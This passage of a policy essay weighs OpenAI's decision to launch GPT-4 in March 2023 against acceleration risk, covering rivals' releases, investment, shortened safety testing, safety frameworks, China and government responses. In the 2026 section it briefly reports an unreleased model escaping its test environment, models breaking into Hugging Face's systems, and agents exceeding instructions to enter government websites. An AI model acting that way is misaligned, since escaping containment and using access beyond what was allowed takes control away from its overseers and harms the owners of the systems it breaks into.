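But disclosure doesn't make the launch safer, and OpenAI disclosed very little. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, finds a similar pattern across eight public release documents from four developers. Companies now answer to the public partly through these documents, even when they keep the evidence that matters most to the release decision internal. OpenAI deserves credit for revealing that the forecasts existed, but readers can't use them to judge its decision.

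### Forecasts as one input

OpenAI can also argue that the forecasts were only one input to its decision, since they were predictions about acceleration and not advice on whether to launch. Similarly, an unemployment forecast is only one of the things a government should consider when it sets interest rates.

This is correct, and it answers anyone who thinks OpenAI was obliged to do whatever would reduce acceleration most. However, a forecast is an input to a decision only if some possible forecast would have changed that decision. If OpenAI would have launched in March even if its forecasters had expected a delay to prevent a dangerous race, it used the forecasts only to describe the risk. OpenAI has never said what forecast would have persuaded it to wait.

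### Time to adapt

OpenAI could argue, in line with its policy of iterative deployment, that an earlier launch gave society more time to get used to GPT-4 before a stronger system arrived. Even the forum commenter who blamed OpenAI for driving the race accepted part of this argument, writing that research on controlling AI had moved very slowly until about the time of GPT-3 and had flourished once researchers had capable models to experiment on.

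We can extend the earlier calculation of how much time a delay gains to compare this benefit with the harm from acceleration. If the launch raises the industry's pace by 25%, waiting six months to release GPT-4 postpones a much more powerful system by only 1.2 months. People then have 4.8 fewer months (6 − 1.2) with GPT-4 before the more powerful system arrives.

The March launch is the better choice if a month of experience with GPT-4 is worth more than a quarter of a month of extra time. This threshold equals the fractional increase in the industry's pace, so if the launch doubled that pace, a month of experience would have to be worth more than a whole extra month.

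This argument for OpenAI is stronger than it may first appear, because a launch has to speed up the industry a great deal before the lost time exceeds the added experience. But the extra months of experience are probably less valuable than average. Unless the powerful system was very close, people would have had plenty of time with GPT-4 either way, and they were already learning from ChatGPT. Safety researchers could also have studied GPT-4 privately before its public release. The forum commenter thought these researchers mainly needed a few years with the models they already had, which they would not get in a faster race.

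### The less careful rival

The last defence is that if OpenAI had waited, a less careful company might have taken the lead, set the industry's norms and earned the money to build the next generation of models. On this view, a delay could have made the race more dangerous.

This could justify the launch only if a less careful rival could have overtaken OpenAI within six months. It is not obvious that such a rival existed in March 2023. Anthropic had a strong model but had shown more restraint than OpenAI. Google had far greater resources and was hurrying to catch up with ChatGPT, but until then it had been slower than OpenAI to offer chatbots to the public. OpenAI may have known of a more worrying competitor, but it did not mention one in section 2.12.

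The defence also relies on treating a lead in sales as a lead in technology. OpenAI could have kept training its next model while GPT-4 stayed off the market. It would have lost customers and feedback, and eventually perhaps investment, but its researchers would still have known how to build GPT-4. A six-month delay would probably have reduced its technical lead only slightly.

Even a small chance that a delay would put a less careful company in the lead could justify not delaying, if the harm were great enough. If the chance were 5%, the harm would have to be more than 20 times the benefit of waiting. Someone who believes that the leader will one day control AGI might accept that figure, but it is much too high for a temporary lead in chatbots.

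Without limits, the argument would justify almost any release, because it depends only on the existence of a less responsible competitor, not on how dangerous the model is or how much the launch would speed up rivals. Most AI companies believe they are more responsible than at least one competitor. If two companies each think this of the other, both can use the argument to launch early, and each launch gives the other a new reason to hurry.

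The argument is much more reasonable if a company has to name the rival, give evidence that it is close and careless, and show that falling behind would do more harm than launching. OpenAI's Charter already includes part of this test. In it, OpenAI promises to help a careful rival that comes close to AGI first, so fear of being overtaken should count as a reason to launch only when the rival is careless.

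A company can also accept that less careful developers will catch up and still hold its model back, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. According to *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic wanted defenders to get ahead before less responsible developers had the same hacking abilities. This justified waiting because the organisations with access could use the time to repair their software. OpenAI would have needed an equally clear use for a six-month delay to GPT-4, such as running the tests that the Alignment Research Center had been unable to carry out.

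## What rivals and governments did after the launch

In the year after OpenAI launched GPT-4, its rivals released much stronger models, investors put far more money into AI, and governments began to intervene. This looks a lot like the acceleration OpenAI had warned about, though some of it had begun before March 2023. The evidence differs for the three parts of OpenAI's definition of acceleration risk: shorter timelines, lower safety standards and bad norms.

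### Rivals' releases

Anthropic released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot two days later, and Google opened Bard to people on a waiting list on 21 March. None of these companies could have built a chatbot in a week, so GPT-4 could have moved their launch dates by only a few days. Google ran Bard on a small version of its model to save computing power, and early users found it clearly weaker than ChatGPT. That suggests Google was in a hurry, but it had announced Bard in February, before GPT-4 came out.

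Later releases are better evidence of whether GPT-4's launch sped up rivals. In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. In May it released PaLM 2 and announced that it was training a stronger model, Gemini. Meta let almost anyone download its Llama 2 model in July. Google released the largest version of Gemini in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March, almost a year after GPT-4.

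Claude 3 would have settled the hypothetical forecasting question used earlier, whether a rival would match GPT-4's MMLU score of 86.4% by 31 March 2024. It scored 86.8% less than four weeks before the deadline, so the answer was yes. Google advertised a score of 90.0% for Gemini, but had let the model try each question many times. With the usual method it scored 83.7%. A forecast about Google could therefore have been right or wrong depending on which method the question specified.

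Releases have since become much more frequent. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, calculated that the major labs released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, every 29 in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in 2026, a rise from about 10 models a year to about 46. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress became nearly five times as fast, because the count also rises when new companies join or when a company splits one large improvement into several small ones.

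The research group Epoch AI measures progress more directly with an index that combines many tests of ability. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best score then rose by 14 points per year, whereas models without this technique had improved by 6. The clearest speed-up therefore came 18 months after GPT-4, from a new method that OpenAI itself introduced. GPT-4 may still have contributed, because companies need time to turn new investment into chips and chips into better models.

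### Money and forecasts

Investment in AI grew sharply. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, increased its sales of data-centre products from $4.3 billion in the quarter ending April 2023 to $18.4 billion in the quarter ending January 2024. In September 2023, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which had reportedly been trying to raise $300 million at the start of the year.

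Investors had started to react before GPT-4. *A Scoping Review of ChatGPT Research in Accounting and Finance* (2024) describes a study by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, who found that companies more exposed to generative AI had better share returns after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft had announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023.

New companies also joined the race. In Gan's model, each lab has a "hurdle", the reduction in danger that would make it accept another month of delay. This hurdle rises with the number of labs, so each new lab makes the existing ones harder to slow down. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, but he had incorporated it on 9 March, five days before OpenAI launched GPT-4.

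Experts also came to expect powerful AI sooner. The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. In the first survey, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2060. In the second, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier.

The shorter forecasts don't show that GPT-4 made powerful AI arrive sooner, because the researchers may only have learned that AI was further along than they thought. But if investors believe a shorter forecast and spend more, that could help powerful AI arrive sooner. GPT-4's influence on the forecasts can't be separated from ChatGPT's, because OpenAI released both between the two surveys.

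### Time for safety testing

The most striking evidence on safety standards concerns OpenAI itself. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week, to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says one current tester called this reckless. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* says the report concerned the o3 model, and that people involved said OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. OpenAI was one of the companies cutting back on safety under competitive pressure, a mechanism it had itself described in 2023.

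Shorter tests can miss serious problems. A person familiar with the GPT-4 tests said testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months, Windows Central reports. OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests of nearly final models. Automation can save time on routine checks, such as running thousands of harmful prompts, but it is less useful for finding problems that nobody yet knows to look for.

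The comparison between six months and a few days is also somewhat unfair. The six months covered all of OpenAI's safety work on GPT-4, including training the model to behave better, while the few days are how long particular testers had with a new model. GPT-4 didn't set a high standard for how long outsiders get with a finished model, since the Alignment Research Center never got to test the final version before its release.

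Windows Central cites a report that OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024, before its safety team had run its tests. Yet OpenAI told the OECD that more than 100 outside red teamers had used various versions of the model for several months before the launch (OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*). Both accounts could be true if the outside testers had plenty of time with early versions but the safety team had very little with the final one.

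Like OpenAI, other companies have given outside evaluators little time with their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found that evaluators generally still got days rather than weeks, although some recent tests had lasted longer and let evaluators read the model's reasoning. With more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, then correct and repeat them. But the developer has to assign staff to help them and may have to postpone the release.

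Racing would explain these short testing periods, but so would more frequent releases. A company that updates its model every two months can't spend six months testing each version, and a small update may not need it. Charnock and colleagues accept that limited access might be enough for a minor update, but say a large jump in capability needs much more. Short tests are therefore worrying mainly when the model is a big advance. o3 probably was, since it came only four months after OpenAI released the full version of o1 and was considerably better at mathematics and programming.

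### Standards in 2026

OpenAI became more cautious in some ways in 2026. In August it paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the new safeguards. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early evidence suggested that the company's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety rules.

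OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in early September. It covers subjects that hardly appeared in the GPT-4 card, such as whether the model follows restrictions, whether it behaves differently when a task looks like a test, and how well people can monitor its reasoning. The British AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each contributed tests of the model's alignment.

Later that month, OpenAI again halted training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had more safeguards. Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should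 have to document the safety of a training run before continuing it. This requirement would apply much earlier than the tests of GPT-4, most of which took place after training had ended.

Some safety standards have risen since 2023. Companies now test for more dangers, and OpenAI has been willing to stop training, which is a bigger sacrifice than delaying a product. But models have become far more dangerous, so the risk that remains after stricter tests may still be larger than it was with GPT-4. OpenAI tightened its safeguards only after its models had caused incidents, which is also what would happen in a race where companies cut precautions until something went wrong.

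An experiment offers some support for the link between competition and carelessness. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants in a game where they repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and their fear of falling behind all helped to explain unsafe choices, which did not depend only on a general willingness to take risks. By this logic, GPT-4 could have made rivals less careful by putting them visibly behind. But the participants had no customers, regulators or safety staff to restrain them, so the experiment is a weak guide to how much less careful a company would become.

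### Good norms and bad ones

OpenAI had hoped that other developers would follow its example on safety, and to some extent they did. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul the same month, 16 companies promised to publish similar policies.

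METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that the policies share, including conditions for halting development if a model becomes dangerous before the company has suitable safeguards, a timetable for tests, and a promise to draw out a model's full abilities so that the tests don't underestimate it. Most of this goes beyond what OpenAI promised in the GPT-4 system card.

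Companies' promises to let outsiders check their work are weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for its commitment to have third parties vet its testing methods, because the policy mentioned only general advice from outside experts. Some of these voluntary practices have since become legal duties. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document explaining how it meets the new requirements in California and the European Union.

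Secrecy about training also spread, at least among the leading American companies. In 2022 Google disclosed that PaLM had 540 billion parameters, but when it released PaLM 2 in May 2023, two months after GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and design details. OpenAI has continued the practice. The GPT-6 Astra card has about a page on data and training and more than sixty on safety tests.

The GPT-4 technical report may have made it more acceptable to leave the main technical facts out of such reports. But Google had already become more secretive in response to ChatGPT. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023, before GPT-4 launched, Google told its researchers to stop sharing their work until the company had turned it into products.

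Other developers were more open. Meta published Llama 2's weights, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described the design and training of its V3 model in detail in December 2024. In Gan's model, complete openness would remove one cause of racing. If all labs published their findings at once, they would share the same level of capability, and each would bear all the danger that its own research added. Even companies that publish their weights keep some findings to themselves, so they fall well short of complete openness.

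Secrecy may also slow competitors down, so it is not clearly a bad norm. Publishing safety tests while hiding training methods might be a reasonable compromise, as long as outsiders can verify the tests.

### The study of international stability

OpenAI's second study in section 2.12 dealt with international stability. OpenAI predicted that GPT-4 would affect other countries mainly by increasing demand for competing products. It did not explain its method, and it named only four of a "lengthy list" of accelerants, the background conditions that speed up AI development.

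The prediction is plausible because many people abroad could not rely on OpenAI. The company did not offer ChatGPT in China, so a Chinese bank impressed by GPT-4 had to buy a similar model from a Chinese developer. Governments elsewhere might also want a domestic supplier to avoid depending on an American company for important technology.

The accelerants work in different ways:

- Government innovation policies provide money and computing power. For example, a state-funded institute in the United Arab Emirates released the Falcon model in 2023.
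- Informal alliances between states can help them share technology or coordinate their investments.
- Scientists pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out, when they work together or change jobs. The founders of the French company Mistral, which began in April 2023, had worked at Google DeepMind and Meta.
- Export control agreements are meant to slow another country's progress, but they also give it a reason to develop its own technology.

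All four conditions existed before GPT-4. For instance, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022. OpenAI apparently meant that a launch has a larger effect where such conditions already exist.

### China

Baidu's launch of Ernie Bot partly fits OpenAI's prediction. At the presentation, chief executive Robin Li admitted that the bot was not perfect and said Baidu was launching it because the market wanted it. OpenAI had expected this kind of demand, but Baidu had already announced the March launch in February, so the demand came from ChatGPT. GPT-4 mattered more as a standard to reach. When Baidu presented Ernie 4.0 in October 2023, Li said it was in no way inferior to GPT-4.

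The Chinese government slowed these products down at first. Baidu could not open Ernie Bot to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after new rules on generative AI came into force. OpenAI's published examples include ways governments speed AI up, but none where they slow it down.

Chinese developers later became much stronger competitors, especially in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek's R1 attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. A year later, several companies released models around the Lunar New Year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5, and notes that Zhipu trained GLM-5 entirely on chips from China's Huawei. The use of Huawei chips supports the idea that export controls encourage a country to make its own, but it doesn't show that China progressed faster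 than it would have with unlimited American chips.

A shortage of computing power can still hold a developer back. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on one combined index in 2026, but within days Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't serve them all, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It also finds that the best open-weight models from any country have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. If competitors are about seven months behind, a leader that delays a release by six months gives up most of its lead in released products, even if it keeps improving its models in private.

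OpenAI was therefore right that foreign competitors would find plenty of demand. But this was a fairly safe prediction in March 2023, because Baidu had already scheduled its launch. It would have been more useful to estimate how much of the demand GPT-4 would create.

### Governments and the pace of development

Governments outside China also began to act within weeks. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023 and allowed it back about a month later. In June the European Parliament added rules for the large models behind chatbots to its draft of the AI Act. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November and set up the institute that now tests models before release.

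In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. By outside estimates, that threshold was about five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4, so the rule was aimed at its successors. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

These responses partly support the earlier argument that a delay would also have made governments react later, but ChatGPT probably caused much of the government reaction too. The Italian authority named ChatGPT in its order, and far more politicians had used it than had used GPT-4.

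In 2023 OpenAI decided for itself how to release GPT-4, but by 2026 the American government was directly influencing launch dates, as it did with GPT-5.6.

OpenAI has also begun to ask for rules that would bind its rivals. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) called for "pacing the frontier" through joint action by labs and government measures, and promised concrete proposals. In November, OpenAI proposed shared safety standards. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, and said its own pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage. It has not yet specified the first limit or how a developer would pass the check.

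This is a more practical response to racing than a delay by one company, because it would reduce each developer's fear of being overtaken. OpenAI does not regard all competition as harmful. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI did not mention these benefits when it described racing in section 2.12.

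### What GPT-4 could have caused

A rival needs many months to train a large model, but it can change a launch date in a day. GPT-4 is therefore least likely to have inspired the releases closest to its launch on 14 March 2023. Its effect on research and investment would have appeared later, when it is harder to separate from other causes.

| Event | Date | Could the GPT-4 launch have caused it? |
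|---|---|---|
| Google announces Bard | 6 February 2023 | No |
| Musk incorporates xAI | 9 March 2023 | No |
| Anthropic releases Claude and Baidu presents Ernie Bot | 14 and 16 March 2023 | No, though it could have affected the exact dates |
| Open letter asks for a pause on models stronger than GPT-4 | 22 March 2023 | Largely |
| Google merges its AI laboratories | April 2023 | Partly, but ChatGPT had already alarmed Google |
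| Amazon invests in Anthropic | September 2023 | Partly |
| Google and Anthropic release models that rival GPT-4 | February and March 2024 | It could have affected their timing and quality |
| OpenAI releases reasoning models | September 2024 | Only indirectly, through investment |

GPT-4's clearest effect was to give other developers a target. For the next year, they compared their models' scores with GPT-4's, and their investors could see how far behind they were. This might have led a company to train a larger model than it had planned, which would bring more powerful AI sooner, but it might also have led a company to delay a release until its model was good enough to compete.

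A model released soon after a rival's may not be a response to it. Zhipu released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and many people on social media called it a cheaper alternative to Opus, according to Fast Company Middle East. But Zhipu can't have trained it in a week, and the timing fits the Lunar New Year, when Chinese companies compete for attention. *Punctuated Equilibria* suggests that developers expect their rivals to release models at that time of year and plan accordingly, so their releases come close together.

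A company could respond to a rival's launch within days if it kept finished models in reserve. Some commentators suspected Anthropic of this in 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 and retook the lead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* finds that the sequence fits such a strategy but that no public evidence confirms it. If American labs do hold models back, a competitor's launch leads them to release a model sooner but doesn't change when they were able to build it.

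### Why nobody can compare the two launch dates

Every other developer learned of the March launch on the same day, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with and measure the launch's effect.

The best alternative is to use earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the launch. ChatGPT makes this very difficult because it changed those trends only 15 weeks before GPT-4. A rise in investment in the summer of 2023 could be a delayed response to ChatGPT, a response to GPT-4, or both.

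The effect may also be too small to detect. By the earlier calculation, if the launch raised the industry's pace by 10% to 25%, a six-month delay would have moved later milestones back by roughly two to five weeks. Ordinary events can easily hide a difference of that size. For example, Google took nine weeks to release the largest version of Gemini after announcing it.

In the invented example, the forecaster gave a 55% chance of a rival release after a March launch. Claude 3 met that condition, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405, slightly better than the 0.5 that a 50% forecast would get. The 45% forecast for a September launch has no score because GPT-4 launched in March.

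### Attempts to measure the effect of a release

Economists have tried to measure the effects of AI releases with event studies of financial markets. They estimate how an asset normally moves with the market, then treat any unexpected movement around a release as the market's reaction. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market. If the market rises by 0.5% on the day of a release, the shares should rise by 0.6%. If they rise by 2.6%, the other 2 percentage points may be a reaction to the release.

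*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) applies this approach to many releases, extending Andrews and Farboodi's list of major models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. It combines announcement dates with financial data, ratings of the models' quality, and Metaculus users' median forecast of when the first general AI will arrive. Such a study can show whether a release changed what investors or forecasters believed. It does not measure what Google's managers did, although rising share prices can make it easier for a company to spend more.

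This method is especially hard to apply to GPT-4. Investors expected the model, so part of their reaction came before the launch. Silicon Valley Bank had collapsed four days earlier, and the US government published its monthly inflation figures on launch day, so share prices were moving sharply for other reasons. Anthropic and Google also made announcements that day.

Researchers have also looked for racing among smaller developers. *Racing to Release* (2026) studies people who adapt open models and share the results on Hugging Face, where they may feel pressure to publish quickly after a new base model appears. The large number of developers and releases there allows comparisons that are impossible for GPT-4. But success there means recognition from the community, and a hobbyist who publishes too early risks much less than a company with a frontier model.

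Records from inside rival companies would be more informative than any of these studies. For example, if they showed that on 13 March 2023 Google planned to test a model for three months, and that a week later it cut the tests to one month, citing GPT-4, that would be strong evidence of acceleration risk as OpenAI defined it. Lawsuits have made some of OpenAI's internal emails public, including one from 2022 in which Altman argued for using a release to discourage competitors. No comparable record from a rival about GPT-4 seems to have become public.
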